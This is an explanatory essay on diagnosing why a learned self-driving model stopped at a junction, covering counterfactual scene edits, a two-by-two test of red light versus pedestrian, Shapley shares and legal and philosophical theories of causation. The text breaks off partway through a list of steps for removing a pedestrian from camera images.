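# Red light or pedestrian? Testing why a self-driving car stopped by editing the scene

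## What does it mean to ask why a driving model stopped?

In many current self-driving cars, a learned system called a driving model takes in camera images and other measurements and plans the car's motion over the next few seconds. Engineers who repair these models and investigators who look into accidents need to know what the model was responding to when it produced a given plan. The plan doesn't include this information, and several features of a road scene often call for the same manoeuvre at the same time.

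A car is stopped at a junction, facing a red light, with a pedestrian on the crossing directly ahead. Either the light or the pedestrian alone would justify stopping, so an onlooker learns very little from the stop about what in the stream of images caused it.

Scenes like this are common. Xiaomi EV's *DriveFoundry* (2026), a report on a driving model and its annotated data, includes one with red signals, several riders crossing instead of a pedestrian, and vehicles on the far side. The written annotation mentions both the signal and the riders, but each scene also has a single label for how the car should adjust its speed. This scene is labelled "stop for static constraints", which also covers stop signs, while a crosswalk with two pedestrians and a dog on it is labelled "yield". Anyone who later counted only the labels would record a stop for a signal and miss the riders.

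### From camera images to a plan

A driving model outputs a planned trajectory, a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the series has 64 points, ten per second, and each point has two coordinates and a heading. When the plan is to stay still, the 64 points lie almost on top of one another. The inputs are images from several cameras at several recent moments, the car's recent motion, and sometimes a line of text such as a navigation instruction.

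Self-driving systems differ considerably in how they get from input to output. Older systems divide the work: one part of the software detects objects and signals, another predicts where other road users will go, and a third plans the car's motion, often by explicit rules. Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving cars, has a planner of this kind. Its *Behavior Velocity Planner* loads modules as plugins and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic rules. The module described in *Traffic Light* uses the signal's state to determine whether the car may enter the junction, and plans a stop if it may not. A separate module, described in *category crosswalk*, makes the car stop for people on a crossing, wait, and move off once they have cleared it.

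With software like this, an engineer can largely look up why the car stopped by checking which module called for the stop. At the junction above, both modules would have done so. The engineer can also use the rules to predict how the car would behave in scenes that never took place. For example, according to Autoware, the crossing module yields only when the pedestrians' signal is green or unknown, so if someone walks out against a red pedestrian signal, another part of the software has to stop the car. These explanations and predictions are only as reliable as the software's detection. The rule for red lights responds to whatever the camera software reports as red, and Autoware lists this dependence among the module's limitations.

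An end-to-end model has no such modules. Engineers train one network to go from sensor data to a planned trajectory, without writing any rules about signals or crossings. Whatever the network learns about red lights is spread across its parameters, and the larger *DriveFoundry* model has nine billion of them. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast such black boxes with models like decision trees, whose structure shows directly how each feature affects the outcome.

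Engineers build vision-language-action models (VLAs) on a language model that also accepts images, and many of these models write a sentence or two about the scene along with the trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Alpamayo does this. The language model encodes the images, the motion history and a prompt, then writes, word by word, a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures, which are converted into a trajectory. At every layer, the action expert has access to the language model's stored intermediate results for the images as well as for the text. A red light in the image can therefore affect the plan without going through the text, so the model's stated reason needs testing like any other account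 of the stop.

### What counts as the reason

"Why did it stop?" can reasonably be read in several ways, only one of which is about how the model works. In that reading, the reason for the stop is the feature of the input that the model's output depended on, meaning that changing that feature alone would have led to a different plan.

The law gives a different kind of reason, because a red signal obliges any car to stop, whatever its model computes. *DriveFoundry* includes an annotated question about which constraint remains at a junction with a stop sign if the vehicle on the cross street disappears from view. The answer, that the sign still requires a stop, is correct as a statement about traffic rules, but it would be just as correct for a car whose model had never responded to a stop sign.

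We also can't determine why a model stopped from what its designers intended. *DriveZero* (2026), another Xiaomi report, describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward in a simulator. In one experiment, the engineers attached the state of each traffic light to the planner's map, presumably so that the planner would use it. The trained planner still ran red lights at a rate of 3.88 percent, counting only scenes in which the recorded human driver had obeyed the signal. Giving a planner information allows its output to depend on that information but doesn't guarantee that it will.

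In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain a car's behaviour in short animated traffic scenes, and 382 others to rate the explanations. The raters preferred explanations in terms of goals to counterfactual ones, and participants referred to the mental states of a self-driving car as readily as to those of a human driver. In one of the paper's examples, which closely resembles the junction, a car stops while pedestrians cross. One can say that it would not have stopped if they had not been crossing, or that it would have run them over if it had not stopped. The second statement sounds like an explanation of the type people seem to like. But it only describes what would have happened if the car had kept going with the pedestrians still there, so it is true of any car in that position, including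 one whose model responded to the red light alone.

The first sentence has a long history in philosophy. David Lewis gave the counterfactual theory of causation its best-known form in the 1970s. Roughly, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first, and to judge this one compares the actual course of events with the most similar course in which the first event is missing. (The rough version has a well-known gap, overdetermination, in which each of two causes would have been enough by itself, so that taking away either one changes nothing.)

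Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, expressed the idea mathematically by distinguishing between observing a value and setting it. Suppose we collect every recording in which the light was green and count how often the car stood still. Those recordings differ from the red-light ones in more than the light, since fewer people are crossing and the traffic is moving. Now suppose we take the single scene at the junction and set the light to green, leaving the pedestrian in the road. This is an intervention, which Pearl writes with the operator *do*, and its result can be quite different from what we would expect from the count. The philosopher James Woodward specified that an intervention must influence the effect only through the supposed cause. If turning the signal green also smudges the pedestrian, we can't tell whether the signal was responsible for a change in the car's plan.

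We can write a driving model's plan as π(L, H, Z, ε), where π is the trained model, L is the state of the light, H is the presence or absence of the pedestrian, Z is everything else in the input (the car's speed, other vehicles, the weather) and ε is any random noise the model draws. In this scene, the plan depends on the light if π(green, H, Z, ε) differs from π(red, H, Z, ε) with H, Z and ε unchanged. An engineer can test this by storing the input, altering it, and running the same network again from the same random seed, which is impossible with a human driver because the same moment can't be repeated.

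The result applies to one scene. Gajcin and Dusparic call such explanations local, while global explanations cover a model's behaviour as a whole. Even if a model's plan depends on the light at this junction, it may well depend on something else at the next.

### Why a recording leaves the question open

Studying the recording more closely would not show why the model stopped, because traffic engineers design junctions so that the possible causes occur together. Pedestrians get their signal to walk when the cars' signal is red. The vehicle ahead brakes for the same light, as does the one in the next lane, and cross traffic starts to move. By the time the pedestrian is halfway across, the car's own speed, which is also an input to the model, has been zero for several seconds. The model would have produced the same 64 points whether it was responding to the red light, responding to the pedestrian,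 copying the car in front, or staying still because it was already still.

*DriveFoundry* gives an example of the same difficulty in explaining another vehicle's stop. In one scene, a black SUV stops in the lane beside the car at a red light. It may be stopping for a pedestrian, the signal or a queue, and according to the annotation, "its stationary state alone does not reveal the cause".

More recordings are of limited help. A large collection will include a red light with no pedestrians, and perhaps a person crossing on green, but on other streets, with different weather and traffic. The model's behavior there may not carry over to the junction in question. To use those scenes to explain this stop, an analyst has to assume that the remaining differences don't matter, and whether they matter is most of what the analyst is trying to find out.

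Benchmark scores, the standard summary of many recordings, have the same weakness. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) write that an outcome "can be right for the wrong reason". Their example is a model that never comes near a pedestrian because it always plans short trajectories, and so scores as well as one that yields. In *DriveZero*, a planner with no information about traffic lights scored 93.35 on one set of scenes, against 94.76 for a planner that had it. The gap is small partly because the benchmark, nuPlan, does not count red-light violations in its score. *Driving on Memory* (2026) warns that strong scores can even come from shortcuts that do not require perceiving the current traffic. A high score is therefore compatible with almost any of the accounts of why the model stopped.

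### How imitation teaches the wrong cue

These alternatives matter because training does not reliably teach a model to use the right cue. Most end-to-end models learn through imitation learning, in which engineers collect recordings of an expert driver and adjust the network until its output matches what the expert did. This procedure rewards the network for using any pattern in the input that predicts the expert's action, even if the expert was not responding to that pattern.

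The standard account of the problem comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which begins with a thought experiment about two copies of one network. Copy A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Copy B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned from the extra information to brake when the lamp is on. The lamp comes on only after braking, so nothing prompts A to start braking when a pedestrian steps out.

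De Haan and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on two simulated control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown), all common test problems. For each, they trained the same network on two versions of the same demonstrations. In the "confounded" version, the input also included the expert's previous action, as an extra number or, in the games, as a small symbol drawn on the screen. The "original" version left that information out or replaced it with random noise. Like the dashboard lamp, the previous action predicts the next action very well, but the expert doesn't respond to it.

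Both versions matched held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When the networks acted on their own, the original version approached expert performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while the confounded one needed far more demonstrations or failed altogether. In Pong, the confounded network earned less reward despite having lower error on held-out demonstrations, so the usual check on a trained model, whether it predicts new recordings from the same source, favored the worse network.

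For driving, the 2019 paper relied on results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who had trained models in the video game GTA V with and without the history of the car's own positions. The model with the history predicted the demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving, however, it covered little more than half the distance of the other model and averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38) and more interventions (2.94 against 1.30).

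De Haan and colleagues proposed intervention as a remedy. Any of the n input variables may cause the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network to handle all of these sets by masking random subsets of its inputs. Then they searched for the right set, either by asking an expert what to do in states where the masked versions disagreed, or by letting different versions act and comparing their rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen trial episodes were enough to find the true causes. The method needs inputs that are divided into separate variables, which raw camera images are not, and the researchers had tested it only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

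The brake lamp on the dashboard is an effect of braking, whereas the red light and the pedestrian at the junction are both good reasons to brake, and a careful human driver responds to each. But the recordings don't force a model to learn both. When the two occur together, a network that has learned to respond to either one matches the expert, so training corrects it only in scenes where only one is present. Red lights without pedestrians are probably common enough that a network that detects only pedestrians should fit the data badly. A network that relies on pedestrians together with stopped cars and its own speed might fit it rather well.

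The car's own speed can also influence whether a model stops. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a model in the CARLA driving simulator on single camera images and the car's current speed. In the demonstrations, a stopped car, for instance at a red light, nearly always stays stopped in the next instant. The model learned to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stopped too much and had difficulty setting off again. They called this the inertia problem and reduced it by training the same network to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes it towards visual cues such as the state of the light.

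Later work has found the problem in newer designs. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) examined 50 simulated episodes in which a car still got stuck at traffic lights. For cases where the car stayed put after the light turned green, the researchers found the other scenes that produced internal features most similar to the one the network was using. In 56 percent of cases those scenes contained a red light, and in 18 percent a pedestrian crossing. Both candidate explanations for the stop at the junction appear in these results, though feature similarity is weaker evidence than an intervention.

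*PlanT 2.0* (2025) does report an intervention, in which the car was rotated by hand in scenes where oncoming traffic blocked the way around an obstacle. At 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, and the model no longer took the oncoming traffic into account. The training data contained only successful overtaking manoeuvres, so a car already at an angle had always gone on to complete one.

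Researchers disagree about what to call these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work denied causal confusion outright and attributed the failures to a shift between the situations in training and those the model's own actions create. The paper concludes that each instance has so far needed its own fix, apart from the demanding general remedy of consulting the expert during operation, and that the failures remain "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". VLAs, which add language, drive better on some tests, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) considers it unclear whether the gains come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts through the text.

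### What hangs on the answer

The reason for the stop matters at later junctions where only one of the two causes is present, even though the car stopped safely at this one. If the plan depended on the pedestrian alone, the car will drive through a red light whenever the crossing is empty, possibly into cross traffic that has a green. A car whose plan depended only on the light will set off on green towards someone who is still in the road. A model that stopped because it was following the car in front will also follow that car through a red light.

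*Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two current end-to-end systems, LEAD and SimLingo, on simulated routes with road works, jaywalkers and people hidden from view. Both ran red lights. Most of the violations happened in daytime, when signals should be easiest to see, so poor visibility is unlikely to explain most of them. A count of violations cannot show what the two models were responding to instead.

The answer also determines the repair. A model that ignores traffic lights needs training scenes with a red light and an empty crossing, or a penalty for running red lights. More footage of pedestrians won't help. *DriveZero* added a traffic-light term to the reward, which cut the planner's violation rate from 3.88 to 2.03 percent. The change also lowered the benchmark score by 1.2 to 3.1 points across all six test settings, so a team looking only at that score would have rejected it.

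## Which edits would separate the red light from the pedestrian?

The most direct test is a counterfactual edit, which changes one element of the input. An engineer turns the signal green, leaves the pedestrian on the crossing and runs the driving model again. If the new planned trajectory crosses the junction, the stop depended on the light. Removing the pedestrian while keeping the light red tests whether the stop depended on the pedestrian.

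Much current research considers one object at a time. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects one by one from front-camera images of 210 real street scenes and measured how far each removal moved the plan of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) define explaining a road user's action as identifying the object that caused it. They concede that this is a simplification, because actions can have several causes, and add that no extensive dataset labels more than one.

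Single edits are hardest to interpret when the car's plan doesn't change. Suppose the light is edited to green and the car still plans to stay stopped. The light may still have mattered, because the model may have been responding to both the light and the pedestrian, and the pedestrian is still there. The model may also have been responding to the pedestrian alone, or to neither, and copying a stationary car in front.

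A positive result is ambiguous too. If the car sets off when the light is edited to green, the model may stop for red lights in general, or only when a pedestrian is also present.

Making each edit separately helps, but the results can be ambiguous. If the car stays stopped both times, the red light and the pedestrian may each be enough to stop it, or something else may be keeping it stopped. Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the same problem in research on the inside of neural networks, where researchers switch off one component at a time and check whether the output changes. In one example, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Switching off either one barely changes the third, so researchers would conclude that neither matters. Mueller proposes testing combinations of components.

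### The two-by-two test

The missing run combines both edits, a green light and an empty crossing. It completes the two-by-two test, which covers every combination of red or green light and pedestrian present or absent. The rest of the input and the random seed stay the same in every run. The engineer also needs to define a stop, for example as a plan that covers less than 2 metres in the next five seconds.

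Given a stop in the original scene, five patterns have a straightforward reading:

| What the stop depended on | Red, pedestrian (original) | Red, no pedestrian | Green, pedestrian | Green, no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light alone | stop | stop | go | go |
| The pedestrian alone | stop | go | stop | go |
| Either, each enough by itself | stop | stop | stop | go |
| Both together | stop | go | go | go |
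| Something else | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The middle two columns are the single edits. They can't distinguish the third row from the last, which differ only in the final column.

Each of the three edited scenes can come out as stop or go, which gives eight possible results. The table omits three of them. In those three, the car stops when both the red light and the pedestrian are removed, but goes in at least one scene that still contains one of them. No sensible driving rule would produce this. More likely, the double edit damaged the image, or the plan is so close to the 2-metre line that random variation moves it across.

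A stop in all four scenes points to a third cause. The vehicle ahead is an obvious candidate. Another is a second traffic light, since many junctions show the same signal in more than one place and recolouring only one leaves a red light in view. Some models can also stay stopped because the car's own speed is zero.

Each additional candidate doubles the number of scenes, so k candidates need 2ᵏ versions, which means eight for three candidates and 32 for five. Mueller considers it intractable to test every combination of a network's components. Testing every combination of a few objects in a street scene is feasible but laborious, because somebody has to make and check every edited image.

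Another method needs only k + 2 versions, including the original. Remove all the candidates, confirm that the car now sets off, and then put them back one at a time. This shows which candidates are enough by themselves but misses any that work only in combination. For network components, Mueller similarly recommends both activating a component where it was inactive and switching it off where it was active. The two-by-two test already covers both adding and removing, because turning the light red in the green, empty scene produces the same scene as removing the pedestrian from the original.

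On David Lewis's standard reading of counterfactuals, the past stays fixed until about the moment of the change, so the light turns green and the pedestrian stays in the road. One could object that this scene rarely occurs, because the junction's controller coordinates the car and pedestrian signals, and the pedestrian would probably have been waiting on the kerb if the light had been green. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking, because it goes from an effect back to its cause and then forward to another effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis excluded it from judgements about causes.

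This is the right reading here because the question is about the driving model, not about how junctions work. But the engineer must also decide what to do with the pedestrians' own signal. If it still shows "walk" while the cars have green, the two signals conflict. If the engineer turns it red as well, the edit changes two things. The choice can affect the result even for software with explicit rules. Autoware's crossing module has a rule about the pedestrians' signal, so it would yield in the first version and not in the second. Running both versions shows whether the choice matters.

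### Why neither single edit should move a good model

A competent driver stops at a red light whether or not anyone is crossing, and waits at a green light while someone is still in the road. Of the four combinations of light and crossing, the driver therefore stops in three and goes only when the light is green and the crossing is empty.

So a good driving model should produce the third row of the table. Its stop at this junction is overdetermined: the red light and the pedestrian are each enough reason to stop, so neither single edit should change its plan. An engineer who made only single edits would find no effect from either one, and might report that the model ignores both even though it handles both correctly.

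At this junction, a large response to a single edit is evidence of a fault in the model. Treating it as a clean finding is the reverse mistake, and just as easy to make. A model that sets off when the light is changed to green does so with a pedestrian in front of it, and one that sets off when the pedestrian is removed runs a red light.

The same problem affects any method that ranks objects by how much the plan changes when each one is removed. If a pedestrian and a second red light also give the car reason to stop, removing one red light may barely change the plan. That light can then rank near the bottom of the list, below an object that should not influence the car at all. Panda and colleagues give a similar example, with a person on a crosswalk and two red signals, and describe the entanglement of one object with the rest of the scene as "a fundamental limitation of single-object counterfactual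 attribution".

When the light is green, a pedestrian who is halfway across may be out of the car's lane within two or three seconds, so a good model might plan to wait and then move off before the five seconds are over. A stop-or-go label doesn't show that plan, which is one reason to look at distances.

### A worked example with distances

The following numbers are invented. They give the distance that a driving model plans to cover in the next five seconds, starting from rest.

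| | Pedestrian present | Pedestrian absent |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| Green light | 14 m | 20 m |

Write D(light, pedestrian) for the planned distance. Four comparisons change one thing at a time:

- Turning the light green with the pedestrian present adds 14 − 0.5 = 13.5 m.
- Turning the light green with the crossing empty adds 20 − 1 = 19 m.
- Removing the pedestrian while the light is red adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 m.
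- Removing the pedestrian while the light is green adds 20 − 14 = 6 m.

The effect of the light depends on whether the pedestrian is there, and the size of that dependence is the interaction:

D(green, absent) − D(green, present) − D(red, absent) + D(red, present) = 20 − 14 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 m

The light's two effects differ by 5.5 (19 − 13.5), as do the pedestrian's (6 − 0.5).

With the 2-metre definition of a stop, this model belongs in the first row of the earlier table, because whether it stops depends only on the light. When the light is green, the pedestrian shortens the plan by 6 m, so the model responds to people on the crossing, but not enough to stop for them. The two single edits on the original scene, 13.5 m and 0.5 m, don't reveal this response and suggest that the pedestrian hardly matters.

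The interaction is positive, as one would expect when either cause can substitute for the other. It would be negative if the model needed both causes before it stopped. Some of the 5.5 m interaction may reflect only a limit on how far the plan can shrink, because the red light already holds the car to a plan of 0.5 m and a pedestrian can hardly shorten that. Mueller similarly notes that graded outputs make partial causes in networks easier to detect, but that a cause whose effect lies on a plateau will still look negligible when tested alone.

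### What the Shapley shares hide

Making both edits adds 19.5 m to the plan. One way to split this increase between the light and the pedestrian is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Explanation tools such as SHAP apply it to the inputs of a learned model, and Spieker and colleagues use SHAP to rank features of driving scenes.

The rule averages what each edit adds over every possible order of the edits. Changing the light first adds 13.5 m, and removing the pedestrian then adds 6 m. Removing the pedestrian first adds 0.5 m, and changing the light then adds 19 m. The light's share is therefore (13.5 + 19) / 2 = 16.25 m, and the pedestrian's is (0.5 + 6) / 2 = 3.25 m. The light gets five sixths of the 19.5 m total.

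This division is fair in that the order of the edits doesn't affect either share, and the shares add up to the whole effect. But it reduces four measurements to two numbers and splits the interaction equally between the causes, 2.75 m each. The two shares don't show that the model plans to drive 14 m with somebody on the crossing, which is the most alarming number in the example.

Very different models can even have identical shares. A competent model that plans 0 m in the three scenes with a reason to stop and 20 m in the fourth has shares of 10 m for the light and 10 m for the pedestrian. A dangerous model that stops only when both are present, and plans 20 m in the other three scenes, has the same shares. Their interactions differ, at +20 m for the competent model and −20 m for the dangerous one. An engineer who publishes Shapley shares should publish the four distances next to them.

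Even the four distances don't show how the car's speed changes along the way. A car that accelerates steadily from rest at 1.6 m/s² covers 20 m in five seconds. It could cover 14 m in the same time by accelerating more gently from the start, at 1.12 m/s², or by waiting about 0.8 seconds and then accelerating at 1.6 m/s². Whether either plan endangers the pedestrian depends on how soon the car reaches the crossing and whether the person has left its lane by then, so judging the danger requires the positions along the planned trajectory.

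### What to call the cause

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about events with two sufficient causes. Their theories differ on which causal claims the results of the driving model's four runs support, though not on the results themselves. This matters to anyone who has to write down why the car stopped.

The junction has the same structure as the standard example in which an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest, lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes such cases with equations. Let L = 1 if the light is red, H = 1 if the pedestrian is present and S = 1 if the car stops. A model that stops for either follows S = max(L, H), while a model that needs both follows S = min(L, H).

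The simplest account is the but-for test (no injury but for the act), which is the legal form of the basic counterfactual idea. Halpern calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. A single edit is a but-for test on a driving model, and it has the weakness already described. Under this test, neither the match nor the lightning counts as a cause of the fire, and neither the light nor the pedestrian counts as a cause of a good model's stop. The test does give the right answer for the pair, since the car would have gone if both had been absent. Lewis thought that symmetrical cases like this made poor tests of a theory, because people have no clear judgements about them, but an accident investigator still has to record a finding.

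Under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from earlier work by Hart and Honoré, an event is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. The red light qualifies because a set that includes the light but not the pedestrian was enough to stop the car, and would not have been enough without the light. The pedestrian qualifies by the same reasoning. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, describe Wright's work as the most successful and influential in the area in recent years.

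Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". In his example, Pamela drinks poisoned tea, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poison and the drinking still seem sufficient for her death, so the poisoner appears to be a cause under the test. Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set of conditions any more sufficient, because she dies either way. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), Wright defends the test by requiring causal sufficiency, which is stricter than merely analytical or empirical sufficiency.

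With a driving model, part of this difficulty goes away. An engineer can take the scene with a green light and an empty crossing, change the light to red, and see whether the car stops. "Sufficient" then means sufficient in this scene, with everything else unchanged. This test doesn't show which cause made the car stop when both were present.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more formal definition of actual causation, or what caused a particular event. Roughly, X caused an outcome if both occurred, the outcome depends on X under some permitted contingency, and X contains nothing superfluous. A contingency is a setting of other variables, which may differ from their actual values. If the pedestrian is absent, the stop depends on the light, so the light is a cause. If the light is green, the stop depends on the pedestrian, so the pedestrian is also a cause. In the two-by-two test,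 applying this definition means comparing each singly edited scene with the fourth scene, which has both edits.

However, the definition can count something as a cause when most people would not. If a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to use the poison, the victim survives. Either the antidote or the absence of poison is enough for survival, just as either cause was enough in the forest fire, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) calls this kind of problem a "serious defect" and repairs it by adding a theory of what is normal, which rules out far-fetched contingencies. Halpern later acknowledged that the repair gives the analyst a great deal of freedom, since a suitable choice of what counts as normal can make any causal claim false.

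The result also depends on which values the analysis allows each variable to take. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which one factory discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause harm. The second factory's discharge is not a cause if the first can discharge only 0 or 15 units, but it is a cause if the first could also have discharged 4. Something similar can happen with the invented driving model. With only red and green lights in the analysis, the pedestrian is not a cause of the model's stop. Suppose that under an amber light the model would plan 5 m on an empty crossing and 1 m with the pedestrian there. Once the analysis includes amber, the pedestrian becomes a cause of the stop at the red light, although the model has not changed.

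Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restricts the contingencies further by letting an analyst hold other variables only at their actual values. When either the red light or the pedestrian is enough to stop the car, the pair is the cause and each is only part of it. When both are needed, each is a cause in its own right. This separates the third and fourth rows of the table, which the older definition does not do. The drawback is that "the car stopped because the light was red" is no longer strictly true of a model that behaves well.

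Whether something counts as a cause also depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. Halpern shows that the match and the lightning each become a cause again if the description of the fire includes its intensity, which may be greater when the two combine. In the invented model, removing the pedestrian changes the plan from 0.5 m to 1 m, so the pedestrian is a cause of the plan's exact length but not of the stop.

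Andreas and Guenther (2022) instead set aside whether the outcome occurred and ask whether it follows once the supposed cause occurs. They argue that their analysis handles more cases, including overdetermination, than any account based on contingencies.

All of these accounts treat causation as yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add degrees. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one winning vote became decisive, so each winning voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter has a degree of 1. If a model stops for either a red light or a pedestrian and both are present, removing the pedestrian makes the light decisive, and vice versa, so each has a degree of 1/2. If a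 stationary vehicle ahead would also have been enough, all three would have a degree of 1/3. If the model stops only when both the light and the pedestrian are present, each has a degree of 1.

There is some evidence that people think this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment, based on a game in which groups counted triangles, where this measure predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did. But how people assign responsibility is not evidence about how a network computes a plan. The measure also ignores the size of the changes it counts, and Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition". In the worked example, a 2-metre limit for a stop gives the light a degree of 1 and the pedestrian 0. If the analyst instead counted every plan shorter than 15 m as one in which something held the car back, the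 light and the pedestrian would each get one half from the same four distances.

### When the light came first

So far, the red light and the pedestrian have both been present from the start. Suppose the light turns red while the car is approaching. The car begins to brake, and two seconds later a pedestrian steps onto the crossing. By the time the car stops, the scene looks exactly as it did in the earlier case.

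This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect before another can. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, though Billy's would have done so a moment later. Nearly everyone says that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, but under the but-for test neither throw is a cause. Pre-emption is hard to separate from overdetermination even in formal theories. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues that the Halpern-Pearl account contains an anomaly in how it draws the distinction.

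Lewis's solution was to trace a chain of intermediate events, each depending on the one before. This works when the second candidate drops out early. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins take aim, and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. Once her bullet is in the air, the death depends on it, and no similar chain leads back to the second assassin. The method fails for Suzy and Billy because Billy's rock is also in the air and would break the bottle even if Suzy's vanished in mid-flight. According to Halpern, showing that one cause was at work and not another requires a variable whose value would have differed between the two cases. If two people fired at a victim from opposite sides, the side on which the bullet entered can show who fired it.

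For the car, the trajectory the model planned before the pedestrian stepped out can play this role. If that trajectory already ended at the stop line, the pedestrian stepping into the road did not start the braking.

The engineer should edit the images from the start of the braking to find out why the car stopped, and the latest images to find out why it is still standing. A two-by-two test on the latest images can't show why it stopped, because the light and the pedestrian are both in view by then, and a good model would produce the same four results whichever had come first. If the pedestrian was already visible on the kerb when the braking began, the model may have been responding to the chance that they would step into the road, so the earlier test also needs all four combinations, with the person waiting or absent.

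The reason the car stopped can easily differ from the reason it is still stopped. It may have stopped for the light alone and now be waiting for both the light and the pedestrian. If the light turns green while the pedestrian is still crossing, a good model will keep the car stopped for the pedestrian alone, even though the car has not moved.

To explain an action, the program in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rolls the traffic scene back to a point before the action began. It then simulates many possible continuations and ranks the possible causes by how closely each is associated with the action. The program can go back by a fixed amount or to the start of a distinct change in the car's behaviour. This suits a question about why a car began to brake, but a rollback to before the stop would go too far for a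 question about why it is still standing.

The result of an edit also depends on whether the car carries out the new plan. In closed loop it does, and the scene responds. If the engineer turns the light green as braking starts, the car keeps going, the pedestrian steps out, and a good model brakes for the pedestrian. The car stops with or without the edit, so the light seems to have made no difference. In open loop, the model computes a plan but the car doesn't carry it out, so the edit shows directly that the plan at that moment depended on the light. Open loop is therefore the more informative test for pre-emption, even though it is simpler.

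Pre-emption can also occur inside the network. Mueller describes language models with backup components that affect the output only when researchers switch off another component. If a driving model contained something similar, its response to the pedestrian might affect the plan only when the light turned green. The two-by-two test would still show that either cause was enough. That result correctly predicts what the model will do, but it doesn't establish that the pedestrian contributed to the original plan.

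Finally, because the input usually includes images from several recent moments, the engineer has to decide how far back an edit should reach. Changing only the newest images leaves the past intact, in line with Lewis's reading, and tests whether the car would set off when the light changes. Changing all of them creates a scene in which the light has been green throughout, yet the car has stood still for no apparent reason. In both versions the recorded speed is still zero, which may be enough to keep the car stopped.

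## How is a signal recoloured or a pedestrian removed, and how is the edit checked?

The two-by-two test needs three edited versions of the original scene: one with a green light, one without the pedestrian, and one with both changes. The difficulty of making them depends on the driving model's input. If the model takes a list of objects, an engineer can delete the pedestrian's entry. If it takes camera images, the engineer has to change the relevant pixels without disturbing anything else, and a clumsy edit can itself change the planned trajectory.

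### Editing the data or the simulator

Some planners don't take images as input. The planner in *DriveZero* reads a map in which each segment has a signal state: unknown, red, yellow or green. An engineer can turn the light green by changing that state on the segments the signal controls, without changing the rest of the input. Deleting a pedestrian from an object list is just as simple. These edits are the cleanest, but they don't test the camera software that fills in the list, and an end-to-end model has no list to edit.

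For a model that takes images as input, the closest equivalent is a simulator such as CARLA. The engineer sets the signal to green or leaves the pedestrian out, and the simulator redraws the scene for every camera, including whatever shadows it models. But the images are synthetic, and a model trained on real footage may respond to them differently. The test also uses a simulated junction rather than the one where the car stopped.

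Reconstructing a recorded street in three dimensions narrows this gap. In *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) use camera images, laser scans and tracked bounding boxes to build each scene as a static background plus separate vehicles that an engineer can move. They point out that most such reconstructions store a vehicle's lamps as fixed colours, so a car recorded with its brake lights on keeps them on after the engineer makes it drive away. A traffic signal in the static background presumably has the same problem, which makes these reconstructions better suited to moving a vehicle than to changing a light.

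### Cutting the pedestrian out of the picture

With real images, the usual method is to mask the pedestrian and inpaint the masked area. Yang and colleagues did this on a few hundred recorded frames, in four steps:

1. They located the pedestrian by projecting the dataset's three-dimensional box into the camera image. The dataset also has flat boxes, but for pedestrians who were close and partly hidden, these were not reliably linked to the right person.
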